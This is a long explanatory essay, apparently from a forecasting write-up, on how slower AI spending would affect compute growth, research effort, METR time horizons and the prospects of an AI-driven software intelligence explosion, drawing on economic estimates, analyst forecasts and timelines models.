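| Ten times the researchers, same compute | effort rises 4.6-fold | effort rises 1.8-fold | no gain |
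| Half the compute, same researchers | effort falls 27% | effort falls 33% | effort falls 50% |
| Researchers needed to make up for half the compute | 62% more | no number is enough | no number is enough |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. If researchers' pay rises 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per researcher should rise by σ percent. Compute became much cheaper over the period, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their research costs rose. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which implies that compute and researchers are good substitutes.

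But an operation may be the wrong unit. If models grow a hundredfold, a laboratory needs a hundred times as much compute to run the same number of full-size tests. Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimate using the number of near-full-size experiments instead of raw compute. These experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that they had no good alternative. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The economic model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without more experiments.

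Adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure. This is one reason to prefer the version based on experiments, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training. That assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments, which they needed to observe.

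Both versions also rely on just 27 yearly observations of four companies. The wages are partly guessed, and the staff counts include people outside research. The data come from a period of rapid expansion, so they are weak evidence of how researchers would adapt if compute became scarce. The question was still open in October 2026, when *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI systems that do AI research, noted that experiment compute could be a bottleneck but left it out of the model.

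How far skilled researchers can make up for limited compute may depend on the kind of research. When a method's value appears only in large models, careful thought can reduce the number of large tests but can't replace them all. But researchers can test many data filters in small runs, so a good team working on filters could probably do more with less compute, at least for improvements that carry over to larger models.

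## How to project AI progress if spending slows, levels off or falls

A fall in AI share prices slows AI research only if companies then invest less, the lower investment leaves them with less computing power than they would have had, and the missing computing power would have sped up the research. Each step can weaken or delay the effect, so a forecaster who predicts AI capability directly from share prices will tend to overestimate the damage and expect it too early.

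### From share prices to investment

AI-related shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. On October 29, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell about 12%, their worst day on record (Ma, *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, 2026). On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026).

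A lower share price doesn't reduce the cash a company already has, but it makes selling new shares less effective as a way to raise more. After a 25% fall, the company has to sell a third more shares to raise the same amount. Lenders may also become more cautious. A company that can pay for its data centers out of its own revenue can ignore both problems.

The biggest buyers of AI computing used to bring in enough operating cash to cover their combined capital spending, which is the money they put into long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. According to Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), *Financing the AI Buildout*, capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle totaled about $97 billion in 2020, passed $400 billion in 2025 and will probably top $800 billion in 2026. That would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. They are making up the difference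 with leases, joint ventures and debt, so they now depend more on investors' confidence.

The big technology companies have kept spending so far. In the week of Alphabet's fall, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta kept to their spending plans, and Microsoft said its capital spending would accelerate. Meta announced that it would raise $95 billion by selling shares. The strain has appeared first at smaller companies that rent out AI computing, whose borrowing costs have risen sharply.

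### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs have both published forecasts since the sell-off began, and both still expect spending to rise steeply in 2027, but they disagree about 2028. JPMorgan expects quarterly growth to slow almost to nothing by early 2028, according to 文's *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (2026), a Chinese comparison of several forecasts. Goldman replied on December 3 that investors may be expecting the peak too early, according to 东方财富网's *高盛：2028年全球AI基础设施资本支出或达2万亿美元* (2026).

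| Forecaster | AI capital spending in 2027 | In 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | up 56%, to $1.34 trillion | up 50%, to $2.01 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley | – | up 12% |
| JPMorgan | nearly double, to $1.4 trillion | close to flat from the start of the year |
| Capital Economics | – | down about 10% |
| Entext | up about 25% | – |

The rows cover different kinds of spending. Morgan Stanley's and Entext's figures, for example, include only the largest cloud companies. Goldman alone has at least three figures for 2027. It expects $1.2 trillion from the largest cloud companies and $1.34 trillion for AI infrastructure worldwide, while EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026) gives Goldman's broadest total, $1.8 trillion. Comparing the cloud-company figure for one year with the broadest total for another could give a false impression of a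 boom or bust.

JPMorgan expects a plateau partly for financial reasons. It thinks AI companies will sell $450 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, and that the bond market is close to its limit. Over the next five years the industry would also need $2.9 trillion of equity, most of it from the companies' own cash flow. If that is right, a fall in profits from advertising or cloud services would threaten AI investment more than a fall in share prices would.

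There are already hints of restraint in China, where Alibaba has said it may lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centers. (Developers measure data centers by the electricity they can draw.)

### From investment to installed compute

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a gigawatt of AI data centers costs about $41 billion, roughly two thirds of it for computing equipment. At that price, a $100 billion cut in capital spending removes about 2.4 gigawatts. Goldman expects the world to add 20 gigawatts in 2026 and 35 in 2027.

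Little of the datacenter capacity due in 2027 is still in doubt. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counted more than 24 gigawatts due for delivery that year and in an advanced stage of construction, at 40 sites. Most were more than half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment already in place. JPMorgan says that much of the money companies raise in 2027 will pay for projects in 2028. The autumn sell-off could therefore have only a small effect on installed compute before 2028.

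Shortages of power and equipment also limit how much gets built. Mills reports in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (2026) that Goldman has warned the US power grid is becoming the biggest bottleneck for AI. The International Energy Agency also cites shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). While such shortages last, lower demand may lower prices and shorten waiting lists before it reduces the amount built. If buyers want 45 gigawatts in a year and suppliers can deliver only 35, demand has to fall by more than 22% before the amount built falls.

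When spending does fall, the chips already in place keep working. Annual spending adds to a stock of computers, so the stock can keep growing even while spending shrinks. Suppose capital spending has doubled every year, as it roughly did in 2026 and as JPMorgan expects for 2027, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year as the year before. The latest year's purchases then make up 64% of all installed compute. The table shows what different levels of spending in 2028 would add, if companies install chips in the year they pay for them and don't retire old ones:

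| Capital spending in 2028 | Growth of installed compute that year |
|---|---|
| Up 50% (Goldman Sachs) | 2.35-fold |
| Up 12% (Morgan Stanley) | 2.0-fold |
| Flat (close to JPMorgan) | 1.9-fold |
| Down 10% (Capital Economics) | 1.8-fold |
| Down 50% | 1.45-fold |

Goldman's and Capital Economics' spending forecasts differ by about $800 billion if both start from Goldman's figure for 2027, but installed compute roughly doubles either way. The difference in compute grows if the gap in spending persists. If spending stays flat for several years, annual growth in compute slows to about 1.7-fold in the second year and 1.6-fold in the third, then gradually approaches 1.4-fold.

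### Longer construction times

Compute growth could slow even if investors stay confident. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that bigger projects take longer to finish. A company can rent chips worth up to $30 million almost at once, and buy up to $1 billion worth in about half a year. A $3 billion project needs a new data center, which takes one or two years to build. A $300 billion project would need new chip factories, which take four or five years. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it.

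The extra waiting matters because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once. They prefer to pay for one step, see what it earns and then decide on the next, so each delay postpones all the later steps. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion in about 2030. Epoch AI estimates that longer construction times would push the date to about 2035.

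Even a modest lengthening of each step adds up to a long delay. Getting from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little over five steps of 2.2-fold each. If the first step takes one year and the wait grows by a year for every tenfold increase in compute, the last steps take between two and three years each.

Epoch AI concedes that the effect could be half as large. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money. Investors may also learn to judge a project before it is finished. Events since then suggest that investors haven't been waiting for projects to finish. OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled in 2026, faster than the trend Epoch AI expected to slow. Epoch AI's argument may still apply later, since no company has yet tried to finance a trillion-dollar cluster.

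### From compute to capability

The last step requires a measure of capability that has no maximum score. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI agent completes at a given success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon for software tasks at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how this trend would respond to slower growth in compute. They assume that the time horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute, the product of training compute *C* and software efficiency *A*:

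Y = F(A·C)

If a 1% rise in effective compute raises the time horizon by γ percent, then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Next they assume that software efficiency follows the knowledge production function, with experiment compute as the only research effort. In the long run, efficiency then grows *r* times as fast as experiment compute, where *r* is the returns to research. If training and experiment compute also grow at the same rate, the equation becomes

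growth of Y = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Compute and the time horizon both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. For example, if compute growth slowed from threefold a year to about 1.7-fold, the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in each family share training methods, so differences between them mainly reflect compute. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation among 30 data points, or 95% after correcting for models that balanced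 size and training text inefficiently. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute multiplied the time horizon by 2.8.

The test has weaknesses. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. The line also flattens a little for the largest models. In their main forecast, slower compute growth delays AI that can do week-long tasks by two years, but the delay grows to seven years if the flattening is real.

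A more basic problem is that the test covers only half of the argument. It shows that more training compute gives a longer time horizon when the software stays the same, but it doesn't test whether software progress depends on experiment compute, which Whitfill and colleagues assume. Their other evidence is that compute and the time horizon rose together, but two steady trends can do that for many reasons.

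They also worked out a version in which researchers contribute. Using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year, they found that halving the growth of compute would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small partly because larger training runs contribute directly, regardless of software progress. In this version, extra researchers can partly replace missing compute. If they can't, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates implies, the original result is closer to the truth.

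### The 2033 forecast and what has happened since

Whitfill and colleagues forecast AI progress using OpenAI's 2025 projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. If the old trend continued, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029; with the slowdown, it would do so by 2033. The delay for an 80% success rate is longer, at seven years, because AI would reach that standard later, so more of the progress would come after growth has slowed.

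The time horizon has since grown faster than the old trend. METR (2026) revised its tests in January and found that the time horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, but every 130.8 days since 2023. Soon afterwards, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, as Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

A working month is about 160 hours, so the length of task AI can do must double 3.7 more times to grow from 12 hours to a month. AI would reach month-long tasks by mid-2027 if each doubling takes 130.8 days, and by early 2028 even if each takes 196.5 days. Either date is about when OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, so the slowdown would hardly delay month-long tasks, but it would delay longer ones.

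These dates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tests include few tasks long enough to challenge it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. If AI progress slowed after a spending cut, the tests might not confirm it for some time.

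The faster trend doesn't by itself refute the proportional rule, because compute growth may have sped up too. For the rule to hold exactly, compute growth would have had to rise from threefold to about sixfold a year. OpenAI's compute spending has recently grown threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. If chip performance per dollar also improves 1.4-fold a year, their compute would grow 4.2-fold and 5.6-fold, so the rule may not be far off. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay on the new figures, instead attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of compute and can no longer grow faster than the total.

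### Why the date of a freeze matters

People play a larger role in the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In a 2026 run with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, that milestone arrives in 2030. It arrives in 2039 if compute stops growing at the start of 2027, and in March 2031 if compute stops growing at the start of 2029.

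The nine-year delay arises because a freeze stops the growth of both training runs and experiment compute. Larger training runs account for roughly half of overall progress, and that half stops at once. The other half, software progress, slows gradually. In the model, ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold. Experiment compute has been growing so fast that it supplies around 70% of the growth in research effort, and people supply the rest. After a freeze, software progress gradually falls toward 30% of the pace it would otherwise have had, averaging about half of its no-freeze pace over the first 12 years. Overall progress therefore averages about a quarter of its no-freeze pace over that period, so three years of progress take twelve.

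If the freeze starts in 2029, AI is only about 1.2 years from the milestone at the old pace. At a quarter of that pace, the remaining progress would take nearly five years, but the model projects 2.2. Software progress barely slows in the first year, because a freeze removes only the compute that companies would have added later. With so little progress left to make, AI reaches the milestone before most of the slowdown occurs.

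The same delay affects Whitfill and colleagues' proportional rule, which describes the long run. Suppose compute had been growing threefold a year and then stopped growing. By the earlier formula for frozen effort, the rate of software progress would halve after 11 months with a λ of 1, or after 27 months with a λ of 0.4, which is about what the AI Futures Model assumes for experiment compute. Applying the rule from the first day of a freeze will therefore overestimate the slowdown for the first year or two.

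The 2030 starting point is now out of date. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a more advanced AI, one that can replace a company's best human researchers, to arrive in 2027. A plateau in 2028 would come too late to delay that AI if they are right, but could delay it by years if their forecast is several years too early.

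Such forecasts depend heavily on where the model places the milestone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They have since added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. The 2039 date is therefore best read as illustrating how the effect of a freeze depends on when it happens.

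### Three scenarios

The proportional rule is simple enough to apply by hand. Suppose compute has been tripling every year and the time horizon has been doubling every seven months. Spending here means a developer's yearly bill for compute, much of which it may rent. This bill may keep rising after capital spending levels off, because new data centers will still be opening.

| Scenario | Compute after five years | Time horizon after five years |
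|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing threefold a year | 243 times | 380 times |
| Compute halves, then grows threefold a year | 122 times | 180 times |
| Spending stays flat | 5.4 times | 6 times |
| Spending falls 20% a year | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |

**Flat spending.** If chips keep improving, a flat budget still buys 1.4 times as much compute each year. The doubling time becomes 7 × ln 3 / ln 1.4, or about 23 months. This result depends on what drives software progress:

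| Source of software progress | Doubling time with flat spending |
|---|---|
| Experiment compute alone | 23 months |
| Compute and researchers, with staff still growing 1.6-fold a year | 16 months |
| Neither, so software keeps improving threefold a year | 11 months |

The middle row uses Whitfill and colleagues' estimates for OpenAI. The last row is probably too optimistic, because some software gains appear only as training runs get larger.

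The assumption that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year matters as much as the choice of model. If the figure is only 1.2, the doubling time in the first row rises to 42 months, and if it is 1.6, the doubling time falls to 16 months. Shortages lower the figure, as Anthropic found when it paid extra for short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. A slump in demand would raise it for a while, although chip makers with lower sales might then spend less on better designs.

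Using recent trends instead of long-run ones changes the answer less. If compute has been growing 4.2-fold a year and the time horizon has been doubling every 4.3 months, flat spending would lengthen the doubling time to about 18 months.

If a developer loses half its compute and then returns to tripling it every year, it ends up about eight months behind, because that is how long its compute takes to double. The delay is a year if compute doubles annually after the loss, and about two years if it grows 1.4-fold annually. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how far spending will fall and how fast it will recover.

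Halving one year's compute purchases delays a developer less than halving its total compute. A developer that had planned to triple its compute that year would only double it, and would end the year a little over four months behind schedule. Either delay could be longer if the developer also lays off researchers, who take much longer to replace than rented chips.

If spending keeps falling by 20% a year, better chips still raise compute by about 12% a year, and the time horizon doubles in a little under six years. Compute stops growing only when spending falls by about 29% a year. If spending falls faster than that, the proportional rule wrongly predicts that the time horizon will shrink. Capability would level off instead, because developers would still have their trained models and published methods.

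In a long decline, researchers could no longer find out what works at a larger scale, so they would miss methods whose benefits appear only in training runs too expensive for anyone to fund. Experienced teams would break up, and fewer students would enter the field, as happened after the 1980s. Chip makers would also have less reason to design better AI chips, so the 1.4-fold improvement could decline. Data centers and power lines would remain, so a recovery would be quicker than the original expansion.

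### Could a slowdown help?

Some people think a slower boom would be healthier. Ed Yardeni, a market analyst whom Ma quotes, argues that scarcer capital would go to better projects and lower the risk of overinvestment. Oxford Economics expects a slower buildout to ease inflation by reducing demand for chips. Both arguments concern the economy more than the pace of discovery, but there are similar arguments about research.

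Cheaper compute would help universities and small companies that can't outbid the largest developers. If the leading companies halved their spending and prices also halved, they would use as much compute as before. If they used less, other people could use the freed chips, and might produce more new ideas with them, because adding effort to one approach brings diminishing returns. With a λ of 0.5, four separate approaches with 25 units of effort each make twice as much total progress as one approach with 100.

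That example assumes the four approaches are equally promising and that small experiments can test them. If a method's value becomes clear only in very large models, dividing the compute among many groups could leave none of them able to test it. The history of neural networks supports both sides, since small grants sustained research on them, but they succeeded only after computers had become far more powerful.

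A slowdown could also prevent a worse one later. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that the new ways of financing data centers add debt and hide some of the companies' obligations, which could make a bust deeper. Under the proportional rule, one year of flat spending followed by a return to threefold growth would delay progress by about eight months. A bust in which compute halved and spending then stayed flat for two years would delay it by about two years. A year of flat spending would therefore speed up AI progress overall only if it lowered the probability of such a bust by more than about 34 percentage points.

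## Whether AI systems that do research reduce the need for funding

The projections for a spending freeze assumed that a company has to buy research effort in the form of staff and experiment compute. AI systems that do research would weaken the link between spending and research effort. If better software halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many, so research effort can grow on a flat budget. If the extra researchers then improve the software fast enough, progress could even speed up without new money.

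### The feedback loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make this argument in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They suppose that AI can do every task in AI research and that the stock of chips stops growing. Training a leading model takes so much compute that the same chips could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But the first AI systems able to do this research might be slow. If each copy needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

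As the AI researchers improve the software, their own number grows, but further improvements also get harder to find. The knowledge production function shows which effect wins. With a fixed stock of chips, research effort *S* is proportional to software efficiency *A*. Replacing *S* with *A* in the formula for the growth rate gives

g ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth therefore speeds up if *r*, the ratio λ/β, is above 1, stays steady if *r* is exactly 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

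A high *r* has this effect only when the technology supplies its own research effort. For chip density, Bloom and colleagues' β of 0.2 implies an *r* of 5, but Moore's Law didn't accelerate, because people still had to design each new generation of chips.

### An example with r = 0.7 and r = 1.4

Suppose software efficiency doubles in the first month after full automation, compared with Eth and Davidson's estimate of about six months in 2025. If λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.

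If *r* is 0.7, the next doubling takes 2.7 times as much research as the last one. Only twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so it takes 35% longer. If *r* is 1.4, the next doubling takes 1.64 times as much research, and twice as many researchers finish it in 18% less time.

| Total gain in software efficiency | Time with r = 0.7 | Time with r = 1 | Time with r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
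| 2-fold | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| 32-fold | 9.9 months | 5 months | 3.5 months |
| 1,000-fold | 4.5 years | 10 months | 4.8 months |
| 1,000,000-fold | 91 years | 20 months | 5.5 months |

With *r* at 1.4, the formula gives infinite progress after 5.6 months, which is impossible. In reality, *r* would fall as software approached the limit of what the chips allow, but nobody knows how far away that limit is.

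Progress is also fast at first with *r* at 0.7. Efficiency rises about 46-fold in the first year, slightly more than the 12-fold to 40-fold yearly growth in effective compute in the earlier example, where training compute grew fourfold a year. Efficiency rises only fourfold in the second year. So even a loop that fades could make up for about a year without budget growth.

A smaller λ makes both cases less extreme. If λ is 0.5 and *r* is unchanged, each doubling takes 16% longer than the last in the first case and 9% less time in the second.

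### Estimates of r for AI software

Researchers estimate *r* from the period when people did the research. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Across algorithms in general, for example, the typical improvement on large problems was 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year, which gives an *r* of 4. Eth and Davidson collect these central estimates:

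| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning and scheduling | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. They raise their guess to between 1 and 4 because most of these figures leave out later stages of training and entirely new capabilities. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because chips were improving throughout the period but would not be in their scenario.

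*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer analysis by Ho and Whitfill that puts *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

All these estimates depend on poor data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* notes that counts of papers miss ideas borrowed from other fields, while counts of company staff and compute leave out research done elsewhere. Most estimates also track the compute needed to train a system, but the feedback loop depends partly on the compute needed to run it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* explains that if AI becomes more capable but still needs as much compute to run, the number of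 automated researchers stays fixed. In its model, a fixed number can't sustain exponential growth.

### Software gains may need growing compute

Ho argues in a review for Epoch AI that existing estimates of *r* are too high because they credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, such as the Transformer's growing advantage over older designs. A fairly small correction would change the forecast. A measured *r* of 1.4 falls below 1 for research alone if larger runs produced more than 29% of the progress. The threshold is 17% for a measured *r* of 1.2, and 47% for 1.9.

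Ho also gives a reason to raise the estimates. Several assume that software improves threefold a year, while Ho's newer guess is tenfold. That is about twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, so it would roughly double *r* if the estimate of research effort stayed the same. Weighing both corrections, Ho thinks compute will probably prevent an extreme acceleration, but still gives a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in one year.

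Testing ideas also takes compute. If 1,000 researchers share chips that can run 1,000 experiments a week, each gets one experiment a week. If 100,000 AI researchers share the same chips, each gets one about every two years, and running the AI researchers uses some of the chips too. Whether extra researchers would still help depends on how well they can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of this conflict.

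A shortage of chips already seems to be holding up experiments at OpenAI. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the compute going to them fell by 59% in a week. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If reproducing an old model takes half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many tests on models of that quality. This helps only if such tests are still informative. If a useful test has to be as large as the newest training run, better software doesn't increase the number of useful tests.

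They also expect AI researchers to get more from each experiment by finding bugs beforehand, stopping failing runs early and predicting the results of large runs from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also concentrate on work that needs few large runs, such as improving prompts and tools. Ho adds that improvements in training data may depend less on scale than changes in model design do.

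Choosing better experiments would help as well. Forecasters call this skill research taste, and *TasteVal* (2026) measures it in AI systems and human experts. It estimates that the benefit from better taste doubles with a smaller gain in general AI capability than Kokotajlo's settings for the AI Futures Model assume. With the new estimate, improving taste alone keeps AI research accelerating in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. This result assumes that the measured trend continues and relies on guesses about the parts of taste that the test doesn't cover.

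Another problem is that training a leading model can take three months or more, regardless of how many researchers are available. Eth and Davidson respond that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to train models faster. After a 30-fold gain, a company could cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for making the model more capable.

### Only so much research can run at once

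In the knowledge production function, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, even when λ is below 1. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't be right. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements in sequence.

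Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at one time. The ceiling depends on "parallelization technology", meaning anything that helps researchers divide work, do it at the same time and combine the results. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many factory layouts at once and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. In the past, fields usually had too few researchers to reach the ceiling, but automation could make researchers abundant enough to reach it.

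The outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. The table applies Trammell's three cases to the earlier example with *r* at 1.4, in which each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers and the next doubling takes 64% more research:

| Rise in the number of researchers who can usefully work at once, per doubling of efficiency | Time for the next doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|
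| 100% or more | 82% of the last | The ceiling doesn't matter, and progress speeds up as before |
| 80% | 91% of the last | Progress speeds up, but more gradually |
| 64% | Same as the last | Progress is steady, though possibly faster than before automation |

In this example, progress slows if the ceiling rises by less than 64% per doubling, and an *r* above 1 is then no longer enough for an explosion.

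Trammell gives two reasons to expect a ceiling in AI research. Each step of a training run has to wait for the one before, so adding chips allows more runs at once but doesn't make a single run faster. That requires better technology, such as faster chips. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work, which would take very good coordination among a million AI researchers.

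AI systems may be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy starts with all the information the original has, and it can read another copy's full experiment log at once. Trammell accepts that this could raise the ceiling a lot, but only once. After that, somebody has to keep improving the coordination. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a group of them currently tries fewer different approaches than a human team of equal size.

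Other benefits of automation don't depend on the number of researchers. For example, AI systems could develop better research taste, or be less likely than human employees to leave and found rival companies. Trammell concludes that the ceiling might delay or prevent an explosion, but nobody has measured the ceiling.

Trammell proposes giving AI agents a fixed time to work on a task, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. A researcher could run the experiment with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, and look for the point where extra agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way. Repeating it with better coordination tools would show how far that point moves.

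The main difficulty is that a larger group gets further and so reaches harder problems before time runs out, and the resulting slowdown could look like poor teamwork. One solution would be to compare how long each group takes to reach the same early milestone.

### How much AI speeds up AI research now

AI does a growing share of the work, but people still direct it. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Chan and colleagues. At OpenAI, AI agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays in August for every day a person worked, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI services a day at public prices. But over the previous six months, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

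Estimates of how much AI speeds up research get smaller as they cover more of the research process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a 52-fold gain on a narrow test in which an AI rewrites a small training program to run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold gain. Anthropic's engineers added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before 2025, although the company says this almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI quadrupled their output. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

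Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much research output rises when researchers produce eight times as much code. If they used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is lower, at 2.5, because some AI-written code is longer than necessary or barely useful. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the analysis.

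Research also needs compute, so its overall pace rises less than researchers' output. Kwa uses a formula in which the pace depends on researchers' output to the power 0.55 and on compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, a 2.8-fold rise in output speeds up research 1.8-fold. That fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI had sped up the company's overall progress by well under a factor of two.

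The same formula roughly shows how far AI could make up for a missing budget increase. Suppose experiment compute has been tripling every year. If spending levels off but better chips still raise compute 1.4-fold a year, researchers' output has to grow 1.9-fold a year to keep research effort on its old path. If compute stops growing, output has to grow 2.5-fold a year. A 2.5-fold gain in output between the start of 2025 and mid-2026 is about 1.8-fold a year, so AI may already be improving almost fast enough to offset flat spending on experiments. AI wouldn't replace the gains from larger training runs, and the calculation fails if researchers can't substitute for experiments.

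Outsiders have less data to work with. In July 2026, Epoch AI studied the public code for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. It used three AI models to estimate how many hours an experienced engineer would need to write each accepted change without AI, then added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked.

| Quarter | Days of work by one contributor | Share needing at least 12 hours without AI | Share needing at least 24 hours without AI |
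|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do more than 24 hours of unaided work in a day, so the last column is good evidence that AI speeds up some programming. The 2% in the first quarter is only about two days of work, so the later quarters are a better baseline. Epoch AI treats the hours as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have written less code or simpler code. For the typical change, the AI judges' highest estimate was 2.5 times their lowest. Programming is only part of research, so the study can't show how much faster OpenAI's models improve.

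Chan and colleagues, several of whom work at AI companies, conclude that the productivity gains aren't yet large enough for an intelligence explosion but are probably getting close.

### Compute turned into a proof

In September 2026 OpenAI used AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know since the 1930s whether a smooth flow can break down. The agents proved that it can, by showing that a fluid that starts at rest can develop infinite speeds in a finite time under a smooth outside force.

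OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found its proof. Staff gave several famous problems to groups of agents. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others tried to prove the opposite. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. Staff also used Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them to the others. The winning group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the start. Another AI model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

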